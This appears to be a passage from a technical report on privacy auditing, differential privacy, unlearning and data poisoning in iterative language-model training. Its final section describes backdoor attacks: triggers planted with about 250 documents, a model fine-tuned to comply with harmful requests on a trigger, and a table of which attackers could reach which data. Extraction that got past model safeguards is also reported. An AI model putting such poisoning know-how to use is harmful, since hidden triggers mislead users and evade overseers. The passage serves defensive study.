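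Removing a record from the data can stop a model from repeating a memorised address, but it will not stop the model from guessing one. Chat histories raise a related problem, because people reveal a lot about themselves without saying it outright. In preliminary experiments, Wei and colleagues found that even small models trained on chat histories indirectly revealed the speakers' personas.

### Measuring extraction

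The standard extraction test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training data, and succeeds if the model's most likely continuation matches the other 50 exactly. The test needs a control, because a model can sometimes continue a passage correctly without having seen it. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on a large enough dataset without duplicates reproduced training passages and unseen passages at almost the same rate. An auditor should therefore run the same test on similar text that the model has never seen, and treat only the difference in success rates as evidence of memorisation.

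Carlini and co-workers had already extracted personal information from a language model by 2021. The question since then has been whether the safeguards on commercial systems prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover books from four such systems in August and September 2025. Counting only long, nearly word-for-word passages, their best runs recovered these shares of the first *Harry Potter* novel:

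| Model | Share recovered | Did the team have to get around safeguards? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

Most of the experiments, which covered eleven books still in copyright, recovered 10% or less of the book. Recovering a famous novel is also a poor guide to whether personal records can be recovered, since passages from the novel appear all over the web. Still, the result shows that a model's refusal to recite a text is weak evidence that its weights no longer contain the text.

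### Measuring membership

A membership test gives each record a score, such as the probability the model assigns to it, and flags records that score above a threshold as training data. The success rate, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of training records that the test flags. The false-positive rate is the share of other records that it flags. Researchers often summarise performance across all thresholds as the AUC, which is the chance that a random training record scores higher than a random record from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

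A test's average accuracy doesn't show how reliably it can identify individual people in the training data. Suppose an auditor tries two tests on 1,000 training records and 1,000 others. Test A flags 50 of the training records and none of the others. Test B flags 525 of the training records and 475 of the others. Both are right 52.5% of the time, but test A identifies 50 people with near certainty, while test B gives almost no information about anyone. A useful audit therefore reports the share of training records a test flags at a low false-positive rate, such as 1%.

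The chance that a flagged record was in the training data also depends on how common training records are among those tested. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 people are in the data, and a test flags 10% of them and 1% of everyone else. It will flag 10 people who are in the data and 99 who aren't, so most of its flags are wrong. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, for one of the strongest tests, the share of correct flags fell from nearly all to substantially less when the models were well trained and membership was realistically rare. The test's scores were still useful for ranking records by risk.

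The same arithmetic affects attempts to predict memorisation before training. Borkar and colleagues built a predictor that uses how compressible a text is and how well an existing teacher model predicts it. About 99.4% of the texts it flagged were memorised, but memorised texts made up a quarter of the sample. In the full dataset, the student model memorised only 706 of a million texts. With the same error rates, the predictor would raise about 2,000 false alarms there, and only about a quarter of its flags would be correct.

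The strongest membership tests compare the target model with many reference models. The auditor trains each reference model on a random half of a pool of records, so about half of the models are trained with any given record. The auditor then checks whether the target's score for that record looks more like the scores from models trained with it or from models trained without it. This typically means training dozens of extra models, which *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) calls prohibitive for large systems.

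In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues pretrained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, to find out how well such tests can work. When models made a single pass over a training set of the most efficient size, the AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699 and did not rise or fall steadily with model size. For a model with 44 million weights, replacing one pass over the data with two passes over half of it raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744. Records that came later in training tended to be easier to detect.

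Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but they took their "unseen" records from after the model's training cutoff. A test can then succeed by recognising recent topics, even if it can't detect whether a record was in the training data. Choosing at random which records to leave out of training avoids this flaw.

Morris and colleagues predict that simple tests based on prediction error will fail on the average record once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per weight, as current models have. They checked the formula behind this prediction on models of up to 1.5 billion weights, so applying it to larger ones is an extrapolation. The formula is also of little use for records that are repeated or unusual.

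An auditor needs to measure both extraction and membership inference. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between a record's vulnerability to one and its vulnerability to the other. Membership inference worked almost perfectly on some of the models that Morris and colleagues trained, although the team could not extract any records from them.

### What a self-improvement loop adds

Some precautions that keep a loop accurate increase the risk to privacy. Keeping all human data from earlier generations protects against model collapse, but a person's record then helps to train every generation until someone removes it. Making several passes over scarce data reduces the need to collect more, but in the experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the second pass made membership easier to detect.

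User conversations usually enter during fine-tuning, which comes late in training and uses small datasets. The results on timing and share of the data suggest that both raise the risk of the model revealing personal details, although those experiments used web text and inserted dialogues, not real users' chats. Agent work logs may be even riskier, because an agent handling one complaint may open the customer's account ten times and copy the address into the log each time. A filter that removes duplicate documents would miss these copies because they are all in one document.

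Developers who run short of text may also use agents to look for new sources. These agents are useful because they find text that earlier collections missed, such as old forum archives or files that somebody exposed by mistake. This text is more likely to be private, and fewer people will have checked it.

### How private details pass through synthetic data

Private details can reach synthetic data in two ways. The teacher model may reproduce parts of a record it has memorised, or it may copy details from real records included in its prompt for rewriting.

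In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) used canaries to study leakage from a teacher's memory. Canaries are invented records that an auditor plants in the data and looks for later. The researchers wrote 1,000 canaries and put about half, chosen at random, into the data for fine-tuning Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Each inserted canary appeared 12 times. The model then wrote a synthetic dataset as large as the original.

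A test with access to the model detected canaries that resembled the rest of the data with an AUC of 0.91 on movie reviews and 0.99 on news articles. A test that used only the synthetic text reached 0.74 on the reviews and 0.68 on the articles. With 16 copies of each canary and a false-positive rate of 1%, the test on synthetic text found between 4% and 10% of the canaries, depending on their wording. The synthetic text rarely repeated more than a few words of a canary in a row. Most of the evidence came from small changes in how often certain words appeared together, which a person reading the dataset would not notice.

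The most unusual canaries were the easiest to detect in the model but the hardest to detect in its synthetic text, because a model writing ordinary reviews is unlikely to produce them. Canaries needed 8 to 16 times as many copies to be as detectable in the synthetic text as in the model. Canaries with an ordinary beginning and an unusual ending often worked best.

Borkar and colleagues measured how much memorised text passed from a teacher model with 12 billion weights to student models with 1.4 billion. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a model of the student's size did not memorise when trained without a teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities for each token memorised 18 of these passages, and a student trained on text the teacher wrote memorised 50.

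These small numbers are encouraging, but the synthetic dataset itself poses a separate risk. The teacher wrote each synthetic text by continuing the first 50 tokens of a real one, and a passage counted as memorised if the teacher continued it exactly. The dataset must therefore have contained all 1,955 memorised passages, although the student later reproduced only 50. Anyone with access to the dataset could have read the rest, and a larger student might have retained more of them.

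In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) tested how much private information leaks when records are rewritten before training. They combined 5,000 invented medical records with 100 canaries, each containing a made-up medication name and appearing between 1 and 64 times. One model rewrote all the records, and another then trained on the new versions. In their example, when the first model was told to paraphrase while preserving every medical fact, it kept the made-up name and the patient's name and address. Less information leaked when the model was told to replace rare details with plausible alternatives.

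They also tried a filter that removed names, addresses and similar identifiers from the original records. The filter left the medication names in place, and models trained on the filtered records generally leaked about as much as models trained on the originals. Copies of canaries made up almost a third of the training records, so these effects may be larger or smaller in ordinary data.

Searching finished synthetic text for personal details takes little effort, but a search alone can't establish which details belong to real people. *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (2026) found what looked like personal information in 0.5% to 1.2% of its synthetic samples. At that rate, 500 to 1,200 of the 100,000 examples that Model 1 writes for Model 2 would contain apparent personal information.

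These experiments all stop after one round of synthetic data. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) studies repeated generation, but with a single model that never retrains. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) finds that image models shift from generalising to memorising as they train on their own output. Neither shows what happens to a personal detail in text over five or ten generations. The detail may fade, since students inherit little of what their teachers memorise. It may also spread, if one model repeats it in many synthetic examples and the next model sees more copies.

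### A canary audit of two generations

Suppose the company in the earlier example also fine-tunes Model 1 on 50,000 customer support conversations and wants to know whether private details from them reach Model 2. An auditor invents 400 conversations. Each starts like a normal one and includes an account recovery phrase made of four words drawn at random from a list of 1,000 words. There are a trillion possible phrases, so a model cannot infer the right one.

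The auditor assigns the conversations at random to four groups of 100, leaves one group out of the data, and adds the other three once, four times and 16 times, respectively. This adds 2,100 conversations, or 4% of the new total. The auditor also keeps all the canaries off the web and out of Model 2's other training data, so that they can reach Model 2 only through Model 1.

The audit then has three parts.

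1. Extraction: give each model a conversation up to the recovery phrase, and check whether its most likely continuation is the correct phrase.
2. Membership: draw 999 alternative phrases for each conversation, and rank all 1,000 by how probable the model finds them. If the model has learned nothing about the real phrase, every rank is equally likely, so the phrase lands in the top ten 1% of the time. Flagging only the top ten fixes the false-positive rate at 1% without any reference models.
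3. Synthetic data: search the chat answers that Model 1 wrote for Model 2 for each of the phrases.

The results below are invented. Each row gives the number of canaries out of 100.

| Copies of each canary | Model 1 reproduces | Model 1 flagged | Found in synthetic data | Model 2 reproduces | Model 2 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
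| 16 | 57 | 96 | 3 | 1 | 8 |

The top row is a check on the audit. Chance should produce one flag in 100, whereas ten would mean the canaries had leaked into the data or the test was faulty.

The test flags nine of the 100 phrases that appeared once in Model 1's training data, where chance would produce about one. The model therefore retains traces of some conversations that appeared only once. It reproduced none of the 100 phrases, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. If real customers' details behaved the same way, the model could reproduce details from as many as 1,500 of the 50,000 conversations.

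Three phrases appear in the synthetic data. The company should treat the whole dataset as containing personal information and search it for real customers' details before training Model 2.

For Model 2, two flags among the canaries that appeared once mean little, because chance alone produces two or more about a quarter of the time. Eight flags among the canaries with 16 copies are strong evidence, since chance would produce that many only about once in 100,000 audits. Even if the three visible phrases are among the eight, most of the other five probably reached Model 2 in a way the search missed. The synthetic text may carry faint traces like those Meeus and colleagues measured, or some of the original conversations may have accidentally been included in Model 2's data.

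Other patterns would call for different responses.

| Result | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No canary detected in Model 1, even with 16 copies | The model retains little, or the test is too weak | Repeat with more copies until the test detects some |
| Canaries detected only in Model 1 | The details have not visibly passed on | Restrict access to Model 1, and test its synthetic data again if the prompts change |
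| Canaries detected in Model 1 and its synthetic data, but not in Model 2 | This student did not retain them | Protect or clean the dataset, since another student might |
| Canaries detected in Model 2, but not in Model 1 or its synthetic data | The canaries probably entered by another route | Trace all of Model 2's data sources |

Canaries represent only records that resemble them, so an audit that uses support conversations provides little evidence about leaks from medical files or agent logs. The audit also establishes only a minimum for how much leaks. Establishing a maximum requires a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy. The company can keep the list of planted phrases and test Model 3 and later models for them without planting them again. These tests would begin to supply the missing evidence on leaks over repeated generations of models.

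## Limiting the personal data that the system learns and passes on

By the time an audit reveals that a model has retained somebody's details, they are in its weights and perhaps in its synthetic data too. Prevention is usually easier, because deleting a line from a file takes almost no computation, while removing its influence from a trained model can take as much as training the model again. A developer should therefore consider measures in the order they affect a record, starting with whether to collect it.

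### Collecting less

The only way to guarantee that a model doesn't memorise a record is to leave it out of the training data, although the model may still guess some of its contents. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained how this applies to text copied from the web in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The draft recommends that developers define precise criteria before collecting anything, filter out certain categories of data, and skip sites that typically contain such data or whose operators clearly object to scraping. If a loop uses agents to find new text, the software that fetches pages should enforce these rules,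 because an agent might not follow instructions.

Developers also need a legal basis for collecting personal data. According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, the EDPB's draft guidelines treat consent as generally unworkable for scraping at scale. The main alternative is "legitimate interest", which requires that the developer has such an interest, that it needs the personal data to pursue it, and that people's rights do not outweigh it. National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) objects that developers who crawl the open web cannot filter precisely beforehand because they don't know what they will collect. The objection is weaker for an agent that targets one old forum, since someone can read a sample first. The EDPB accepted comments on the draft until 30 October, and the final text may differ.

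Collecting less data also removes useful knowledge. A developer who excludes health forums protects patients' privacy, but the model then learns less about how rare illnesses affect patients.

The draft does not cover data that a company already holds, such as its users' conversations, although the GDPR does. Whether a company trains on those depends largely on its terms and the user's settings. The main pages are Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. In mid-2026, they set out these rules for consumer accounts:

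| Company | When it may train on chats | What opting out or deleting leaves in place | What happens when a user gives feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When the user's training setting allows it; it may then keep the data for up to five years in de-identified form | Training runs in progress and models already trained | Anthropic keeps the related data for five years |
| OpenAI | By default, unless the user opts out | Earlier conversations, since opting out covers only new ones | OpenAI may train on the whole conversation, even after an opt-out |
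| Google | While the "Keep Activity" setting is on | Chats that human reviewers have seen, for up to three years | Google may use the last 24 hours of chats, even with the setting off |

OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Anthropic's consumer training terms do not apply to its commercial services. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents its current consumer rules, introduced that year, as giving users a choice. According to Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model*, Anthropic previously trained only on the chats of users who had enabled training, and under the new rules it trains on users' chats unless they disable it.

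The feedback rules matter especially in a self-improvement loop because developers most want rated conversations. A user who has opted out may not realise that clicking thumbs-up can release the whole conversation for training. These settings also give no control to the people users write about. If a man asks a chatbot about his mother's diagnosis, he decides whether the company may train on the conversation, and she may never find out.

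### Removing duplicates and identifiers

Models memorise repeated text more readily, so removing duplicates makes them less likely to memorise the records that remain. Deduplication requires little computing, but the filter should compare passages as well as whole documents so that it also catches repeats within a single agent log. Developers often repeat good sources deliberately to improve a model, and they lose that benefit if they remove every duplicate.

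The next step is to remove names, addresses and similar identifiers. The EDPB suggests filters that recognise personal data by its format, which work well for email addresses and card numbers. Such a filter will miss a phrase that identifies someone indirectly, such as "the only vet in the village". The identifier filter that Zhao and colleagues tested had the same weakness. Filters also wrongly delete the names of authors and politicians that the model should learn.

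Removing names does not make data anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), also a draft, set out three criteria for anonymity. Broadly, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to other data, or infer something about the person from it. The GDPR does not apply to data that meet all three, because they are anonymous, but data that fail any one need further analysis. Detailed records of individuals are the hardest to anonymise.

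Whether data counts as personal can also depend on who holds it. In one of the EDPB's examples, a hospital sends patient records without identifying details to an independent research institute, which assesses for itself whether it could identify anyone. In another, a retailer sends customer records to an agency that analyses them on the retailer's behalf. The retailer can identify the customers, so the records are personal data for the agency as well. Similarly, if a company removes names from support conversations and hires a contractor to train a model on them, the conversations are usually still personal data for the contractor.

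### Keeping users' data apart

A system can often use personal data without training on them. For example, a support agent can look up a customer's order in that customer's file without changing the model's weights. This prevents the model from learning one customer's details and repeating them to another. It also makes deletion simple, because the company only has to delete the file. However, the shared model learns nothing from these customers, and the company must control which files each agent can open.

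Separation works only if the company knows whose data it holds, and this need can conflict with removing identifiers. Google disconnects chats from users' accounts before outside reviewers see them. This protects users' privacy, but it is also why Google does not delete those chats when users delete their activity. A company can avoid this problem by replacing each account name with a random code and storing the list that links codes to accounts in a separate system that few people can open. The company still holds personal data, but it can find and delete them.

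### Training with a mathematical limit

Filters provide no guarantee about what they miss. Differential privacy does, because it limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ in a single record, and M is a training procedure that includes some randomness. Let S be any set of possible results, such as all the models that would reproduce a certain phone number. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

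Pr[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) is in S] + δ

*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses this definition, which is standard throughout the field. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely including a record can make any result. At ε = 0.1, it can make a result at most about 1.1 times as likely, and at ε = 2, about 7.4 times.

The number δ (delta) allows for a small probability that the limit fails. It needs to be much smaller than one divided by the number of records. Otherwise, a procedure that published each record with probability δ would meet the definition, even though it would expose about one person each time it ran.

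The inequality also limits membership tests. If a test flags 1% of the records that were not in the training data, then at ε = 2 it can flag at most about 7.4% of the records that were. No audit can establish that such a limit holds for every possible test, including those not yet invented, but the inequality does.

Most private training uses a method called DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a batch of examples, calculates for each one how the weights should change to reduce the error (the gradient), and applies the average. DP-SGD changes this in four ways.

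1. The procedure chooses each batch at random, so an observer cannot know which steps used a given record.
2. It clips each example's gradient, which means shortening any gradient longer than a fixed limit C. If C is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. It adds the clipped gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size.
4. An accounting program tracks the privacy loss over all the steps and calculates the total ε for a chosen δ.

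Developers clip before adding noise because they must limit a record's largest possible effect before they can choose enough noise to hide the record. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* describes free software for these steps and for auditing the result.

### What the limit costs and whom it protects

In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights. It was then the largest openly available language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in 10 billion.

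The amount of noise does not depend on the batch size, so a larger batch dilutes it. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with batches averaging about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, for a total of about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over a dataset of 13 trillion. The usual efficient ratio of 20 tokens per weight would have required only 20 billion tokens. According to the model's announcement (Sinha and McKenna, 2025), the noise also makes training less stable.

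Google compared VaultGemma with two models trained without privacy protection. The figures are percentage scores.

| Test | VaultGemma, 1 billion weights | Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

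Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. Privacy may not account for the whole gap with Gemma 3, which also had a newer training recipe. The largest relative loss is in recalling facts, probably because private training treats a fact that appears in only a few documents much like a private detail. A self-improvement loop already tends to lose rare knowledge, and private training can add to that loss.

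VaultGemma's guarantee applies to a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document or a person. A long document can fill many sequences, and Google sampled some documents up to seven times, counting each copy separately. The ε for a group of sequences is the ε for one sequence multiplied by the number of sequences. A short document that appears in seven sequences therefore has an ε of 14, which allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of 1.2 million and provides almost no formal protection. Someone mentioned on hundreds of web pages has even less formal protection.

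Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages spread evenly across its training data and detected no memorisation. *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, by Diwan, Wang and Alabi, instead used about 14,500 passages that each appeared at least five times in the Pile, a public text collection. Given the first half of a passage, VaultGemma reproduced the second half exactly in 7.6% of cases, compared with 10.7% for Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and 10.9% for Gemma 2 with 2 billion. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's rate rose to 9.8%.

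These results are consistent with the guarantee, which is weak for text that is repeated many times in the training data. They also suggest that private training reduced memorisation of such text. The size of the reduction is uncertain because Gemma 2 is larger than VaultGemma and Llama was trained differently. In a separate test of 200 prompts, two answers contained details of real people, but Diwan and colleagues say this does not prove memorisation because they could not check the training data.

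To protect a person, a developer has to group everything that person contributed and clip the combined gradient. This is rarely possible for web text, because its authors are often unknown, but user conversations are linked to accounts. Private fine-tuning on conversations, with the customer as the protected unit, is therefore more practical than private pretraining. However, private fine-tuning leaves the pretraining data unprotected, as *VaultGemma* warns, and does not erase what the model has already memorised.

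### Passing less to the next generation

Suppose ten generations of models each train on the same customer records at ε = 2. Under a rule called basic composition, the privacy losses add up:

2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 20

The δ values also add up. The table shows the highest share of training records that a membership test could flag if it can examine all the models so far and wrongly flags 1% of other records. The figures leave out δ, which is tiny here.

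| Generations trained on the records | Total ε | Highest share a test could flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| 2 | 4 | 55% |
| 3 | 6 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 20 | Practically 100% |

These are upper limits, and results in real tests usually fall far below them. A developer who keeps the noise settings of every run can often calculate a total well below 20. But the total still rises with each generation, and by the third the simple sum guarantees very little.

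The company in the earlier example can avoid this by using the 50,000 support conversations only once. It privately fine-tunes one model on them at ε = 2, and that model writes artificial conversations. Models 1 to 10 then train on the artificial conversations instead of the real ones. For the real conversations, ε stays at 2 however many models follow, because under the post-processing rule, no computation on a private result can weaken its guarantee unless it uses the original data again.

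A company can easily break that condition by accident. It might:

- compare the artificial conversations with the real ones and keep those that look most realistic;
- score them with a grader that it trained on the real ones without privacy protection;
- put real conversations into the prompt and ask a model to rewrite them;
- choose between two private models by testing both on the real conversations.

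Each of these steps lets the original records influence the result again, so the company must either make that step private as well and add its ε to the total, or use other data. If every generation uses new conversations, the ε for each conversation stays at 2, but a customer who contributed to all ten generations has a total ε of 20.

Training every generation on all the human data protects against model collapse, but ε adds up with each generation. A reasonable compromise is to keep reusing text that carries little personal risk, such as published books and commissioned examples, and to pass personal records through the private model only once. The artificial conversations will lack some rare cases, and the company can pay writers to replace some of these with invented ones.

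If private training costs too much, the company can still limit the personal data that Model 1 passes on to Model 2. It can give Model 2 the coding solutions and leave out the chat answers. It can also tell Model 1 to replace rare details with plausible alternatives, which Zhao and colleagues found reduced leaks. Neither method guarantees that personal data won't leak, so few people should have access to the synthetic dataset.

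### Deleting a record on request

The GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when an organisation no longer needs the data or had no right to use them. Deleting the stored record is straightforward, but it doesn't change model weights already trained on it. Under Anthropic's terms, a deleted chat is left out of future training, but its influence remains in training runs already in progress and in finished models.

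A self-improvement loop makes personal data harder to delete. Suppose a customer's conversation helped to train Model 1, which then generated 100,000 training examples for Model 2. The conversation may have slightly changed thousands of those examples, and no search will find changes that small. To remove its influence completely, the company would have to retrain Model 1 without it, generate the examples again, retrain Model 2, and repeat these steps for every later model. Even this would not reproduce the original process, because the only user ratings are for the old Model 1's answers.

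Sharding reduces the computation needed for exact retraining. Bourtoule and co-workers, in *Machine Unlearning* (2021), split the training data into parts, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' predictions. With 20 parts, one deletion requires retraining only one model, which is about 5% of the work. The combined system is usually less accurate, because each model is trained on less data. Sharding also helps less as requests accumulate, since 20 requests spread at random would affect about 13 of the 20 parts.

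Approximate unlearning trains the finished model a little further so that it predicts the unwanted text badly and everything else as well as before. This takes far less computation than retraining, but it often suppresses the information without removing it. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and co-workers tested models after unlearning, both before and after storing their weights at lower precision, a routine way to make a model cheaper to run. For methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the average share of "forgotten" knowledge that remained rose from 21% to 83% at the lower precision.

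Further training can have a similar effect. Hu and co-workers, in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), fine-tuned such models on small amounts of loosely related text. After training on general information about the *Harry Potter* series, a model again produced passages from the books word for word. Neither study used private customer records, so the rates may differ for those. But a self-improvement loop fine-tunes its models constantly and often compresses them, so a company that relies on unlearning should repeat its extraction tests after each round of fine-tuning or compression.

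Differential privacy is a partial alternative to deleting a record's influence after training. It makes the trained model similar to one that never saw the record, so there is less to delete. If the privacy parameter ε is small and the guarantee covers all of a person's records, the developer has limited that person's influence on the model before any deletion request arrives.

European law has not settled what a developer must do when deletion from the weights is impractical. Under the EDPB (2024) opinion on AI models, a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant, whether by extraction or through ordinary queries (Mondaq, *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*). Regulators decide case by case and expect developers to document their evidence, which could include extraction tests and the ε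 of a private training run.

If a developer used personal data unlawfully, regulators can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order the data erased, according to A&O Shearman's *EDPB publishes opinion on personal data processing relating to AI model development*. The 2026 scraping draft acknowledges that developers cannot yet truly delete personal data from a trained model, but National Law Review criticizes the draft because its requirements do not always reflect this.

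Some developers may claim an exception for research. Legal 500's *The Concept Of Scientific Research In Data Protection Law* (2026) explains that an organisation can refuse to erase personal data if erasure would make scientific research impossible or seriously impair it. Commercial research can qualify, but the EDPB looks for signs such as verifiable results open to scrutiny and researchers who can work independently. A company that trains a product in secret would find it hard to show these signs.

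Until the law is clearer, a company can handle a request in stages:

1. Delete the record from the original dataset, any test sets and the memory files of agents.
2. Search the synthetic datasets for the person's details and remove the examples that contain them.
3. Add the person to a block list, stored in coded form, so that the next web collection does not bring the record back.
4. Filter the current model's answers for the details until a replacement is ready.
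5. Train the replacement from a starting point that never used the record. Fine-tuning the old model again would carry its influence forward.

The company should also tell the person which of these stages it has completed, because the later ones may remain undone for months after the chat is deleted from the account.

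## Working out who can insert harmful data and how much is enough

Somebody may add text to a training set to change the model. To judge this risk, a developer has to work out who could add such text, what they would want to achieve, and how much text they would need. The amount can be very small. In the best-known experiment, 250 documents were enough to give every model tested a hidden behaviour, although they made up less than two millionths of the largest model's training data.

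### What attackers want, what they can reach and what they know

An attacker may want to make the model worse at everything, make it repeat a particular falsehood, or plant a backdoor. The attacker's aim affects how a developer might notice the attack and, according to the experiments described below, how much harmful data the attacker needs as the dataset grows.

| Aim | What changes | What would reveal it | What the amount needed seems to depend on |
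|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | Answers of every kind get worse | Ordinary benchmarks | The poisoned share of the data |
| A false belief | Answers on one subject | Questions about that subject | Unclear, possibly the number of planted documents |
| A backdoor | Answers to prompts that contain the trigger | Tests that happen to contain the trigger | Mainly the number of planted documents |

A small amount of training data can give a model false beliefs that go undetected. *Poisoning the Genome* (Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes work by Alber and co-workers, who replaced 0.001% of the training tokens of medical language models. The models then repeated clinical errors more often but were indistinguishable from clean models on standard benchmarks.

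Access determines what an attacker can change. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) distinguish data poisoning, which changes only the data, from model poisoning, which changes the training procedure. A stranger on the web can attempt only data poisoning, while an insider may be able to do both. According to the review, researchers have hardly studied attacks that delete data. An insider who controls a filter could remove one side of a dispute without leaving a planted document for anyone to find.

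Attackers also differ in what they know. Many published attacks assume that the attacker knows how the developer will train the model, which is realistic for an insider but less so for an outsider. Outsiders may still know a lot about open models, because the developers of those models often publish their data sources and filters.

The company in the earlier example takes data from the web, open-source programs, hired writers, users and Model 1. Suppose 50 writers produce the 100,000 commissioned examples, 2,000 each.

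| Attacker | What they can write to | What they probably know | Most plausible aim | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger on the public web | Pages and comments that the company may copy | Published filters, but not the company's training recipe | A false belief or a backdoor | Most planted text never reaches the dataset |
| Hired writer | 2,000 fine-tuning examples | The format and the company's instructions | A backdoor | Reviewers, and a contract in the writer's name |
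| User with several accounts | Ratings, which decide which of Model 1's answers train Model 2 | How the chatbot answers | A false belief | Model 1 has to give the wanted answer first |
| Thief of an open-source maintainer's account | A program and its tests | How the program works | A backdoor in code that the model writes | Other maintainers may notice the change |
| Company engineer | Datasets, filters and training code | The whole recipe | Any of the three | Internal controls, if the company has them |

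A stolen account gives an outsider the same access as its owner, so the company should rank accounts by what they can write to, regardless of how much it trusts their owners. The table also shows that if 250 examples were enough for a backdoor in fine-tuning, a single writer could supply them all in an eighth of their work.

### The 250-document experiment

In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, which reported what were then the largest experiments on poisoned pretraining. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per weight, the most efficient ratio. They also trained the two smallest models on half and on double that amount.

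The researchers mixed each training set with 100, 250 or 500 documents that associated a trigger phrase with gibberish. They repeated every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They had each model continue 300 ordinary passages with and without the trigger, and measured how much less predictable the trigger made the text, using perplexity per token. An increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

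The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked with 250 or 500 on models of every size, and the increase in perplexity exceeded 200 by the end of training. Without the trigger, the models wrote normally. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens.

| Weights | Training tokens at the efficient ratio | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
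| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell more than twentyfold from the smallest model to the largest. Of the three numbers the team tried, 100 failed and 250 was the smallest that worked, so the minimum for this behaviour is above 100 and may be lower than 250.

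Two further sets of experiments gave similar results. In the first, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and planted a trigger that made it switch from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. In the second, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same pattern when fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

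### Why the number might matter more than the share

A larger dataset doesn't dilute the poison, probably because a rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so they don't contradict what the planted ones teach. As with memorised text, training on other documents still overwrites some of the effect, but larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for the loss.

DNA experiments support the first part of this explanation. Koilakos and colleagues pretrained two models, with 100 million and 800 million weights, on DNA sequences and tried to plant three triggers in each. Five of the six attempts worked. The sixth never did, because the trigger ended in one of the most common sequences in the data, and that sequence appeared many times with its normal continuation. Clean data can therefore prevent a backdoor if they contain enough examples of the trigger.

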